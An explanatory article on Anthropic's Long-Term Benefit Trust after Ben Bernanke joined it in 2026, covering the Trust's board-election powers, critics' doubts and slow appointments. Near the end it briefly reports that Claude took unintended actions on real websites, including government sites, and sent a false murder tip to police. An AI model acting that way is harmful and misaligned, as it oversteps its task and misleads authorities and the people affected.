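# Critics' doubts about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust after Ben Bernanke's appointment

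## What is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and what was said when Bernanke joined it?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) is a body of up to five people who elect most of the board of directors of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Its members, the trustees, have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023 to hold itself to its stated mission, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's long-term benefit. The plans for a stock market listing that the company filed in October 2026 keep the Trust in place.

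On July 9, 2026, Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Ben Bernanke as a member. Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from 2006 to 2014, including during the 2008 financial crisis. Before that, he was an academic economist for more than two decades, much of that time at Princeton. In 2022 he won the Nobel Prize in economics for his work on the Great Depression and the role of banks in financial crises. He is now a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington.

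Bernanke said that AI's potential is enormous, "and so is the range of outcomes", and that the result will depend in part on the institutions people build around it. He credited Anthropic with a governance structure meant "to try to ensure" that the benefits far outweigh the risks. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and president, said that AI may have larger economic effects than any other technology in modern history, and that Bernanke's judgment would help the company anticipate its effects on workforces. According to the announcement, he would advise on Anthropic's economic research, among other things. The announcement covered the Trust's authority to appoint directors in one short sentence, without giving the number of directors.

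Bernanke joined three other trustees, which left one of the Trust's five seats empty. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organisation. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank on defence and foreign policy. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had joined only that January, when Anthropic described him as president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He left the Trust in August for a job at Anthropic.

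Two Fortune articles give different months for when Bernanke started. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, put it in July. Five days later, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, put it in June. July is the safer date because it fits the company's announcement, though the trustees may well have voted some weeks earlier.

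### Why Anthropic wanted a trust

A company's board of directors chooses the chief executive, oversees the senior managers who run the business, and can replace them. In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect the directors, can remove them, and can sue them for failing in their duties. Directors also often receive part of their pay in stock. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it concluded that all these mechanisms push directors to put the stockholders' financial interests first.

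Anthropic thought this was tolerable for most companies, but it worried about externalities, the costs and benefits of a deal that fall on people who never agreed to it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public has no contract with it and so no way to bargain. Anthropic's examples of such costs were pollution from factories, national security risks from weapons makers and systemic financial risk from banks. It expected AI's externalities to be larger than any of these, possibly including threats to humanity as a whole, and thought law and custom were too far behind to deal with them.

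Anthropic's legal form already provided part of the remedy. The company is a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company formed under Delaware law. Its directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. The law therefore allows the board to hold back a dangerous product even if doing so reduces profits.

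But allowing directors to weigh the public interest gives them little reason to do so. Only stockholders, not the public, can elect or dismiss them. Anthropic said in 2023 that the legal form gave its directors latitude but did not make them answerable to anyone other than investors. So it set out to create what it called "a different kind of stockholder", one with votes but no financial stake.

Only the Trust holds Class T, a special class of Anthropic stock. The stock pays nothing and carries no claim on the company's value, but it gives the Trust the right to elect and remove a set number of directors. An explanation published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in October 2023 called the Trust Anthropic's "main innovation", an addition to an otherwise standard public benefit corporation. The number of directors started small and was to grow to a majority within four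 years. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, 2026 for its stock market listing (the S-1), describes the full arrangement, in which the directors whom the Trust elects "will constitute a majority" of the board.

Bernanke is a trustee and has no seat on the board. The trustees vote on who the directors are, the directors choose and supervise the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the company. Anything the trustees want done through the Class T share therefore depends on the directors and then the chief executive. The trustees also advise the board and management directly, but both can ignore that advice.

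In 2023, Anthropic said it did not expect the trustees to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, where it thought safety and profit were mostly aligned. It intended the Trust for extreme events, such as the development of a model that might be catastrophically dangerous. The Trust could then ensure that the company's leaders had reason to test the model carefully, or to protect it from theft by foreign states, before trying to be first to market. This makes the Trust hard to judge, since a body built for rare emergencies may look idle for years whether or not it works.

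The Trust is legally a "purpose trust", which means it serves a stated aim, in this case the same aim as Anthropic's. Most trusts instead exist to benefit named people, who can complain if the trustees neglect them. A separate contract, the trust agreement, sets out how trustees are chosen, what they must do, and how the arrangement can change.

An early version of the trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, was in the documents for Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. It was not due to elect a director until 2023, and the company used the time to rework the legal design and look for candidates. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Shah; Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute; Kanika Bahl, who ran the development charity Evidence Action; Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research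 Center, which works on AI safety; and Zach Robinson, then interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect new ones. Of the original five, only Shah was still a trustee when Bernanke joined.

Anthropic acknowledged that the Trust might not work, calling it "an experiment" and saying it was not ready to recommend the design to others. Because it believed nobody gets such a thing right the first time, it included what it calls failsafe provisions, which let large enough majorities of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. A critic can object that this lets stockholders change a body meant to check their power.

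### What the press made of the appointment

Most of the coverage in July stayed close to the announcement. Jaspreet Singh, for Reuters, gave the basic facts and added that the trustees can appoint and remove a majority of the board, which the company had left vague. Quartz stressed Bernanke's economic role and also mentioned Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in late May and its confidential filing for a stock market listing in early June. It also wrote that trustees are selected independently of Anthropic's management. This slightly overstates their independence, since by the company's own account the existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with the company".

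Bernanke was especially concerned with AI's effect on white-collar employment and the financial risks of the AI investment boom, according to Yicai's *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic监督机构 将关注AI就业与金融风险* (2026), a short Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. The announcement did not include these concerns. The second bears directly on Anthropic, which was itself raising money on that boom. In China, too, 杨, in *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益*, read the appointment as a possible signal to investors that Anthropic's governance was sound, while the company was in dispute with the Trump administration and the Pentagon and preparing to go public.

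The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026) set out the doubts most fully, though briefly. It called Bernanke a rare heavyweight "for a governance structure that critics still question" and reported that sceptics are "unconvinced that mission-governance structures constrain much in practice". Its evidence was OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, whose board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days under pressure from staff and investors. The article said Anthropic faces the same tension because it urges caution while building a $1.5 billion pipeline into Wall Street. It judged that a trust that can name only some directors has "real but bounded power".

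In two sentences on the Trust's supporters, The Next Web reported their view that outsiders who gain nothing from Anthropic's profits provide "a meaningful check" and are better than no check at all. They also think a name like Bernanke's makes the trustees harder to ignore. The article ended by calling the appointment both substance and signal, and said the real test would be the models Anthropic ships.

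The article summarizes the mood fairly, but its argument is thin and its central step is shaky. "Only some directors" understates the Trust's power. Reuters reported the same day that the Trust can appoint and remove a majority of the board, and on most boards a majority is enough to decide. There are good reasons to think the Trust's power is limited, but if so, the limits must come from something other than the number of seats. They could come from the directors, who may not do what the trustees hoped when they elected them, or from the rules by which others can change the Trust. The article doesn't mention those rules, or that Anthropic had kept the trust agreement private. It also names no critics or supporters, so the detailed doubts have to come from other people.

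### Who the critics are

The most persistent critic is Zach Stein-Perlman, who followed the conduct of AI companies on a site called AI Lab Watch. His 2024 post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, made the narrow claim that nobody could tell from what Anthropic had published whether the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and the company would not say how large a majority that took. He added that they might never need to use this power, since trustees who know about it may avoid provoking them. He also suspected that Anthropic withheld the details because they would look bad, but he inferred this from the company's silence, so it deserves less weight than his other points. He wanted the public to be able to see the terms, and did not argue that the Trust should be all-powerful. In a follow-up, *Anthropic's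 Certificate of Incorporation*, he said the matter was not a high priority for him, but he was annoyed that the company bragged about the Trust without having shown that it deserved the credit.

Two other writers examined the Trust as the stock market listing approached. One posts as "loops" on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is often discussed. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found nothing in the pre-listing charter that let other stockholders override the Trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the unpublished trust agreement. The charter also mentioned a second private contract, a voting agreement, which might oblige the Trust to choose directors in certain ways. The other, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, went through the S-1 two days after it came out. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders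 and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report by Theo Francis, described an opaque trust with enormous influence over the company, under rules that investors could not read. Kahn reported critics who objected that the Trust, combined with extra votes for the founders, would leave public shareholders little say over strategy. Stein-Perlman, by contrast, feared that investors could override the Trust. He and these critics could both be right if only some stockholders have power over the Trust, and they all object to its secrecy.

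Corporate law scholars are also among the Trust's doubters, but some helped design it. Anthropic thanked John Morley of Yale Law School, Noah Feldman of Harvard and several lawyers from the firm Wilson Sonsini for designing the Trust and probing it for weaknesses. Wilson Sonsini is also listed among the counsel on the S-1. The designers know the structure better than almost anyone, but they are hardly neutral judges of it.

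Between them these critics have raised seven separate doubts:

- Electing directors may give the trustees little real hold over what Anthropic does.
- The trustees may be slow or unwilling to use the powers they have. When loops wrote in October 2026, one of their board seats had been empty since May.
- Other people may be able to overrule the Trust or rewrite its rules: large stockholders before the listing, the founders and employees after it.
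- Outsiders cannot check most of this while the governing contracts stay private.
- The trustees may be less independent than they look, or may know too little about AI safety.
- Commercial pressure, or a revolt by staff, may break a structure that is sound on paper.
- A famous trustee may improve the Trust's reputation without changing any decision.

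## What power does the Trust have over Anthropic's board?

The Trust's power over Anthropic comes from its Class T share. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) calls the right to elect most of the board the Trust's "one major formal power" and describes its overall powers as significant but narrow. That description is about right. The Trust has a strong legal claim to four of the board's seven seats, but it can't tell the directors who hold them what to do, and it left one of the seats empty for months in 2026.

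### How the Class T share works

Anthropic's charter divides the board into groups of seats and lets different stockholders fill different groups. Only the trustees vote on the Class T seats, so they can fill them with a single Class T share, even though the company has billions of shares. Anthropic can sell any amount of stock to the public without diluting this power. The Trust's rights don't depend on the number of Class T shares either. They stayed the same when Anthropic merged the Trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one on September 17, 2026.

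The share has no expiry date, as Lichtenberg noted. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing let Anthropic convert the share into ordinary common stock only if the Trust and large majorities of several other classes of stockholders agreed.

The right to remove directors matters as much as the right to elect them. Under Delaware law, if a charter lets one class of stock elect certain directors, only that class can vote to remove them without cause, meaning without showing misconduct or something similar. Ordinary stockholders therefore can't dismiss a Trust-appointed director for being too cautious about a new model, and the trustees can't remove any of the other three directors without cause.

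Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" these directors, and it kept the word "generally" in the revised version from November 2, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The word leaves room for exceptions, such as the one Mowshowitz found, that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together.

### From one seat in five to four in seven

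Anthropic gave the Trust this power in stages. In 2023, the company's lawyers explained on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the Trust would fill one of the board's five seats at first, then two, and finally three. Each step would come after a set time or once the company had raised a set amount of money. Anthropic also created a seat to represent its more recent investors.

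Anthropic said it phased in the Trust's power over the board so that it would have time to correct the design if something went wrong, and because it thought a young company runs better with fewer people to consult. Anthropic expected checks on its own power to become more important as its effects on the world grew.

The charter gave the Trust the right to elect a third director, and so a majority of the board, on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total, whichever came first. A reader quoted this clause in a comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The fundraising condition was met first. In the post itself, Stein-Perlman dated the Trust's right to a second seat to July 2024 and its right to a third to November 2024, about two and a half years before the latest date the charter allowed. The board must therefore have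 made its finding around March 2024.

The Trust did not fully use its right to elect a majority of the board until April 2026, some 17 months after it could first have done so. That month it elected Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic said that Trust-appointed directors "now make up a majority of the Board".

By then the board had grown from five seats to seven. The Trust had the right to fill one of the two extra seats, and the common stockholders, who hold the company's ordinary stock, had the other. In October 2026, shortly before the listing, loops found the seats divided as follows:

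| Who elected the directors | Seats | Directors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one seat empty |
| Common stockholders | 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Holders of voting preferred stock, mainly investors | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |

Hastings co-founded Netflix, and Liddell is a former Trump White House official. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and Daniela Amodei's brother. Anthropic never announced that the Trust had chosen Liddell, but loops inferred it by elimination because the occupants of the other seats were all known. The S-1 changed who elects the three directors outside the Trust's control. After the listing, the founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on those seats, enough to decide them.

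Growing the board from five seats to seven cut the Trust's share from 60% to 57%, still a majority. The Trust could in principle lose that majority if Anthropic added two more seats and let other stockholders fill both, leaving the Trust with four of nine. Stein-Perlman at first thought the 2024 charter allowed something like this. He then decided that another clause ruled it out by barring Anthropic from taking away the Trust's powers while the Class T stock existed. He was not sure how that clause fitted with the charter's rules on amendment, and said someone with expertise in corporate law should read it too.

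The S-1 provides stronger support because it describes a majority of the board's "authorized members", which means all seats, filled or vacant. Under that wording, expanding the board would require giving the Trust more seats.

The Trust had been entitled to name a majority of the board for about 20 months when The Next Web wrote that it "can name only some directors". In October 2026, six months after Anthropic announced the majority, Kahn also wrote that the Trust's share of the board was still growing and would "eventually" become a majority.

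The Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, carried by the Utah news site KSL, on Anthropic's S-1. Nasdaq, the exchange Anthropic chose for its listing, uses this term for a company where a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors.

As a controlled company, Anthropic does not need an independent committee to nominate directors, and it used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The Trust is meant to be independent of management but has made it easier for a manager to help pick directors. The committee has no vote on the Class T seats, though, so the effect on the Trust itself may be small.

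### What the Trust's directors can win

Each director normally has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority. If all seven seats are full, the Trust's four directors can outvote the other three by voting together. They could then replace the chief executive or refuse to approve a risky project.

This only works if all four vote together. If one of them sides with the other three, they lose 3 to 4. They can also lose if one abstains, because the vote is then tied at 3 to 3, and loops found that the charter lets the chief executive break ties, provided he is a director and has no conflict of interest.

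Directors can abstain for innocent reasons. Narasimhan, for example, would probably have to abstain from a vote on a large contract with Novartis, and Dario Amodei could then decide the matter if the rest of the board split evenly.

The Trust's appointees lost their majority on Anthropic's board in May 2026, when Jay Kreps, a software executive and one of those appointees, resigned, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. That left three Trust-appointed directors and three others, and the board was still evenly split when Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment on July 9.

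If the three Trust-appointed directors had voted that day against releasing a new model and the other three had voted for it, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have broken the tie in favour of release. To stop it, the Trust's directors would have needed to win over him, Daniela Amodei or Razavi.

Dario Amodei would have had no tie-breaking vote on his own dismissal, because of his conflict of interest. A 3 to 3 tie would have left him in his job. If he had not voted at all, the Trust's directors could have won 3 to 2. With six directors, the Trust's side might therefore have found it easier to remove the chief executive than to overrule him on a product.

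The trustees could have restored the majority by electing a fourth director to the empty seat, which was theirs to fill. The Trust therefore still had its legal power in July, but its directors would not have had a majority to use at short notice. Finding a suitable director can take months, which matters for a body meant for emergencies.

The seat was still empty on October 7, when loops wrote that the Trust "should really get on filling" it. Three weeks later, KSL reported that Narasimhan and Liddell were the members of the board's safety and risk committee and that Hastings was the board's lead independent director. The article mentioned no replacement for Kreps, but this is weak evidence that the seat was still open, since it did not list the whole board. The S-1's reference to a majority does not settle the matter either, because "authorized members" includes empty seats.

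Some decisions may need more than a simple majority. Earlier versions of the charter referred to a list of matters, set out in a private agreement with investors, that could require approval from either the director elected by the preferred stockholders or at least 61% of the directors then serving. Three directors out of five is 60%, and four out of seven is 57%, so on either board the Trust's directors would have needed the vote of at least one other director.

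The 61% threshold looks deliberate, since it is the lowest whole percentage that three out of five (60%) can't reach. The list of matters is private, so outsiders can't tell how much the rule limited the Trust. loops found that the charter no longer contained the rule by October 2026, but suspected that the private agreement still gave the investors' director some powers.

High thresholds can also protect the Trust. In 2024, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* required the approval of at least 75% of the board, as well as a stockholder vote, to change the parts of the charter that govern the Trust. On a board of seven, that means six directors, so any two could block a change. The Trust's directors can therefore defend the Trust much more easily than they can push through a decision of their own, at least on charter changes.

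### Notice, information and advice

The Class T stock also gives the trustees advance notice of certain major actions. According to loops, these include Anthropic transferring a sufficiently capable AI model and the transfer of a majority of its shares. Stein-Perlman found that the 2024 charter gave the trustees five calendar days' notice before Anthropic sold or transferred stock carrying at least half of the total voting power.

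Advance notice of a sale doesn't give the trustees the power to block it themselves. They would first have to persuade their directors to vote against it. If the directors refused, the trustees would need to remove them, find replacements willing to join the board in the middle of a crisis, and elect them before the deal closed. Five days is very little time for that unless the trustees already have people in mind. Stein-Perlman also thought the 50% threshold for notice was too high. As he described the clause, Anthropic could transfer stock with 49% of the votes without giving any notice. He would have preferred a threshold of 2%, though he admitted he didn't know what disadvantages that would have for the company.

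A separate agreement gives the trustees access to the company's information and resources. They can ask for anything reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, its lawyers explained on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The company can refuse for certain purposes, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding costs that would clearly outweigh the benefit. Because the company holds the information, trustees who disputed a refusal would need to know enough about what was withheld to argue for its release.

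The trustees can also influence the board by advising it. A person familiar with the matter told Weinberg and Pau that trustees often attend board meetings. This could matter more in practice than their formal powers, because a trustee at a meeting can hear an argument as it develops and object long before anyone thinks of removing a director.

The Trust also has a role in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for testing its models and adding safeguards as they become more capable. As of 2025, the board consulted the Trust before approving changes to the policy, and the trustees received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release. This gave the trustees a chance to spot a problem in time to object, but the company did not need their approval to release the model.

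### Can the Trust block a decision?

In October 2026, Bilanz described broader powers. It wrote in its German version of the Wall Street Journal's report that the Trust has the authority to fill the board and block important decisions. If this meant that the trustees could veto a product launch themselves, it would answer much of the critics' first doubt.

The charter, as outsiders have read it, gives the Trust two powers that might count as vetoes. First, the Trust can block decisions indirectly through the board, because a proposal fails if the trustees elect four directors and all four vote against it. Second, the charter protects the Class T stock. Anthropic could not convert that stock without the Trust's consent and, on Stein-Perlman's reading, could not strip the Trust of its powers while the stock existed. These protections do amount to vetoes, but only over changes to the Trust's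 own position.

Neither he nor loops reported a right for the trustees to veto ordinary business decisions, and Weinberg and Pau counted only one major formal power. Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that the Class T stock has no other vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, and the filing gives the Trust no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can't delay a model, set a safety budget or fire the chief executive. So "block" most likely means that the Trust can elect directors who might block something. A private agreement could still contain a stronger right, but it would be strange for Anthropic not to disclose a power that would make the Trust look more effective.

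### Why electing a director is not directing one

A director appointed by the Trust has the same legal duties to the company and its stockholders as any other director. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, these include balancing returns against the public interest. She has no duty to obey the trustees, and she would be failing in her duties if she voted against her own judgment because a trustee told her to, even if the trustee was right.

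The directors also have a lot of discretion in how they strike this balance. The trustees might think a model is too dangerous to release, while the directors they elected think the benefits outweigh the risks. Those directors can vote for the release without breaking any rule if they have looked into the matter properly and have no conflict of interest. The trustees probably couldn't sue them over it either, because Delaware reserves lawsuits about this balancing for stockholders with a sizeable holding, and the Trust has one share with no economic value. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% of the shares or stock worth $2 million, whichever is less.

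The trustees can replace the directors. Anthropic argued in 2023 that this power would make a majority of the board accountable to the Trust as well as to stockholders, and would therefore give that majority reason to weigh the public benefit. The argument has some force, because directors usually pay attention to whoever can end their term, and the trustees can keep electing people until they find some who share their view of the risks.

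But it is unclear how much the threat of removal would worry these directors. Hastings is a billionaire and Narasimhan runs one of the world's largest drug companies, so neither needs a seat on Anthropic's board. That makes them harder for management to pressure, which is presumably part of their appeal, but also harder for the trustees to pressure. The Trust's influence then depends mostly on how well it judges people when it elects them. If it chooses directors who care about safety and are willing to vote against the chief executive, it may never need to threaten to remove anyone.

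Removing directors is also slower than making the decisions it is meant to influence. A board can approve a release in an afternoon, while the trustees may need weeks to agree that the directors they chose made a mistake and to find better ones. New directors could withdraw a model from sale, but they could not undo harm it had already done or recover it from a foreign state that had stolen it.

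## How has the Trust used its powers?

As far as the public record shows, the trustees have used their vote only to elect directors, and they have been slow to do it. By October 2026, they had elected three members of Anthropic's board, and probably a fourth. No one has reported that they removed a director or publicly opposed anything the company did.

### Four directors in two years

The Trust's first appointee was Jay Kreps, whom Anthropic announced on May 29, 2024. The same week, TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reported the dates when the Trust would gain its second and third seats, citing Anthropic's incorporation documents and its general counsel, Brian Israel. The table compares those dates with the appointments. The Trust gained its fourth seat later, when the board grew to seven.

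| Director | Announced | Trust could fill the seat from | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jay Kreps | May 2024 | 2023 | Up to a year |
| Reed Hastings | May 2025 | July 2024 | About 10 months |
| Chris Liddell (probably the Trust's choice) | February 2026 | November 2024 | About 15 months |
| Vas Narasimhan | April 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

The first delay is uncertain because, although Anthropic created the Class T stock in May 2023, its lawyers were still describing the Trust's first seat in the future tense that October. It seems unlikely that Anthropic hurried out the announcement of Kreps in response to critics, as some suspected. Critics had asked whether the Trust had elected anyone only days before the announcement, and finding a director usually takes much longer than that.

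When Anthropic announced that Kreps was joining the board, it also announced that Luke Muehlhauser was leaving to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research among other causes. The board therefore still had four directors and one empty seat. The seat stayed empty for a year, until Hastings joined, and for about ten months of that year the Trust had the right to elect a second director.

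When Hastings joined, all five board seats were filled. The Trust had the right to choose three directors but had chosen only two, so one of the other three (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei or Yasmin Razavi) must have held a seat that the trustees could have given to someone else. Stein-Perlman thought it was Daniela Amodei. If he was right, the trustees left the company's president in one of their seats for months. That is an odd way to use a power meant to make the board more independent of management, though they may have thought she was the best person for the seat.

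### Did the Trust choose Liddell?

It is also unclear which directors made up the Trust-appointed majority that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The board then had seven directors, so a majority was four. The Trust clearly chose Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan. The fourth could have been Liddell, as loops inferred, or Daniela Amodei.

Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who follows AI safety, first assumed it was Liddell. After Stein-Perlman suggested otherwise, he decided that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's announcements give this some support. When it announced Hastings and Narasimhan, Anthropic said the Trust had appointed them and quoted Shah, the Trust's chair, on the reasons. When it announced Liddell, it quoted Daniela Amodei and did not say who had chosen him.

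There is also evidence for Liddell. When Anthropic announced in January 2026 that Cuéllar was joining the Trust, Shah credited departing trustees with appointing Kreps and Hastings, but not Daniela Amodei. This suggests that the trustees had not elected her by then. Anthropic could have truthfully called her "Trust-appointed" in April only if the trustees had elected her since January, or if it was using the term loosely. Liddell is therefore a slightly better guess.

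If the trustees chose Liddell, they used all four of their seats to bring in outsiders. If Anthropic was instead counting Daniela Amodei, the majority it advertised included one of its own managers, who is also the chief executive's sister. Anthropic could settle the question by naming the directors the Trust chose.

### Why did the seats take so long to fill?

Anthropic gave no reason for the timing when it announced Liddell and Narasimhan, and the trustees do not seem to have explained it elsewhere. The trustees' defenders point out that the charter set the dates from which the Trust could elect directors, not deadlines by which it had to. They also think the right person is worth waiting a few extra months for. A good candidate may need time to sell shares in a competitor, or to wait out restrictions after leaving a government job. A board can also keep a list of people it could appoint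 in an emergency and prefer not to use it otherwise.

These are reasonable points about ordinary boards and could easily explain a delay of three or four months, but they are less convincing for a delay of ten or fifteen. If the trustees had an emergency list, they also did not use it when Kreps resigned on May 22, 2026, ending their new majority after barely five weeks. His seat was still empty on October 7, four and a half months later, while the company prepared for one of the largest stock market listings ever.

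Some critics go further and argue that normal practice is the wrong standard. Most boards meet a few times a year and leave nearly everything to management. These critics think that if the trustees believe what Anthropic says about the dangers of advanced AI, governing the company should be close to a full-time job. By that standard, even a delay of a few months is hard to excuse.

The slow appointments matter more because Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy in February 2026, two months before Narasimhan's appointment gave the Trust's directors a majority. The Trust had been entitled to that majority since November 2024. If its directors had wanted to stop the rewrite, they would have needed support from at least one director the Trust had not chosen.

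### The people it chose

All four likely choices have run large organisations or their finances, and none built a career in AI safety. Kreps co-founded the data company Confluent and was its chief executive. Hastings ran Netflix for more than 25 years and served on the boards of Facebook, Microsoft and Bloomberg. Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, and then deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) noted that he played a key role in taking General Motors public, which was useful experience for a company about to go public.

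Narasimhan's background comes closest to safety work. He is a physician and scientist who has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, according to Anthropic. Drug companies have to test a product and satisfy a regulator before selling it, and many people who worry about AI would like AI companies to face a similar rule. He should be used to promising products failing their tests and never reaching the market, but that doesn't mean he can tell whether Anthropic's tests of a new model are any good.

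Shah has explained two of the choices. He said the Trust picked Hastings for his "impressive leadership experience, deep philanthropic work, and commitment to addressing AI's societal challenges". Hastings had recently given $50 million to Bowdoin College for research on AI and humanity. When Narasimhan joined, Shah praised him for a career spent "stewarding breakthrough science responsibly" and said the Trust's role was to appoint directors "who will ensure Anthropic responsibly balances" its commitments to stockholders and to its public mission.

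The trustees were therefore looking for judgement, management experience and some interest in the public good. Shah did not mention knowledge of AI risk in either statement, unless "societal challenges" was meant to include it. This fits Mowshowitz's view that the Trust is better at governance than at AI safety.

In a 2024 comment that Kingston quotes, Stein-Perlman called it "maybe quite concerning" that the Trust was "putting non-AI-safety people on the board" after the Trust's own two AI safety experts had left. Muehlhauser, the one director known for work on AI risk, had also just left the board.

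The trustees' approach can be defended. Anthropic already employs many AI safety researchers, who can explain technical questions to the board. A director's harder task may be refusing a determined chief executive, and people who have run big companies are probably better prepared for that than most researchers. Such executives have also spent years hearing optimistic reports from their own staff.

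A director who can't assess a safety claim has to rely on someone who can, and at Anthropic that person usually works for the chief executive. One director with a strong technical background could help the other three know when to be suspicious. The trustees have had four seats to fill and have not yet chosen such a person.

### Removals and resignations

The trustees can remove the directors they elect, but both departures since 2024 appear to have been voluntary. Muehlhauser, whom the Trust had not elected, left for his other work. Kreps announced his resignation.

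We can learn little from the lack of removals. The trustees chose these directors, and three of the four joined within the past two years, so even a very active Trust might not have wanted to dismiss any of them yet. A director who knew dismissal was coming would probably resign first and give a polite reason, so outsiders might not recognise a removal if one happened.

### The Trust's part in the big decisions of 2026

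When Bernanke joined, Anthropic described the Trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Kahn wrote that the trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks and its effects on society. Anthropic made several such decisions in 2026, and they may show whether the Trust acted as a check.

The best test of how the Trust uses its powers is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic had promised to hold back more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards in place, and the rewrite weakened that promise. The board was supposed to consult the trustees on such changes and presumably did, but neither the board nor the trustees have published the trustees' opinion. The trustees may have supported the change, or they may have objected and been overruled, since the board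 did not need their approval.

The new policy may have given the Trust the right to request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports. Such a review would be valuable because it would give the trustees a technical opinion from outside the company. A blog post by thesythesis.ai, in *The Filing*, lists this right among the Trust's powers, but the post is a weak source, and there is no public example of the trustees requesting a review.

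In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any limits and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the two sides went to court. The trustees are not known to have played any part. Someone probably asked Fontaine, who runs a defence policy think tank, for his view, but that is a guess.

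The dispute is also a poor test of the Trust, because the trustees had no obvious reason to intervene. Management itself took the position that lost the company business and government goodwill, and trustees devoted to Anthropic's mission would probably have agreed with management.

In June 2026, Anthropic temporarily took its Mythos and Fable models off the market during an argument with the Trump administration over cybersecurity, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. Anthropic created the Trust for this sort of decision, but the reported pressure came from the government. Wallstreetcn's article described the Trust's powers at some length but did not mention any role for it in the withdrawal.

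If the trustees received the usual safety reports before these models came out, it would be useful to know whether they raised the same concerns as the government, and how the company replied. Kreps's seat was empty that month, so the Trust's directors could not have forced a withdrawal by themselves.

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, including some run by US government agencies. In July, one model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It is not known whether the trustees pressed for the suspension or learned of the incidents much before the public did. The police complained that the company had taken two months to detect and report the false tip, so the trustees may not have known about it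 for much of that time either.

### How to read the silence

At least three things could explain why the trustees have so little to show in public. They may be passive and leave the company to its managers. They may follow its decisions closely and agree with them. Or they may change decisions before anyone outside the company hears of them.

There is some evidence that trustees influence Anthropic privately. They reportedly often attend board meetings, which suggests that they take an interest in the company. A trustee is also usually more likely to persuade the chief executive in private than through the press. Public objections would hurt the company and could make its managers less willing to share information with the trustees in future.

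The trustees may also have reasons to be cautious. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Israel told Anthropic's investors and customers that the same thing could not happen there. He explained to TIME that directors elected by the Trust still owe duties to stockholders. The trustees would know that the company had told its investors not to expect a dramatic intervention. Jesse Fried of Harvard and others also warn, in a paper covered by Fortune (2026), that people appointed to guard a company's mission can harm both its investors and the mission. A trustee who took this warning seriously might intervene only in an extreme case.

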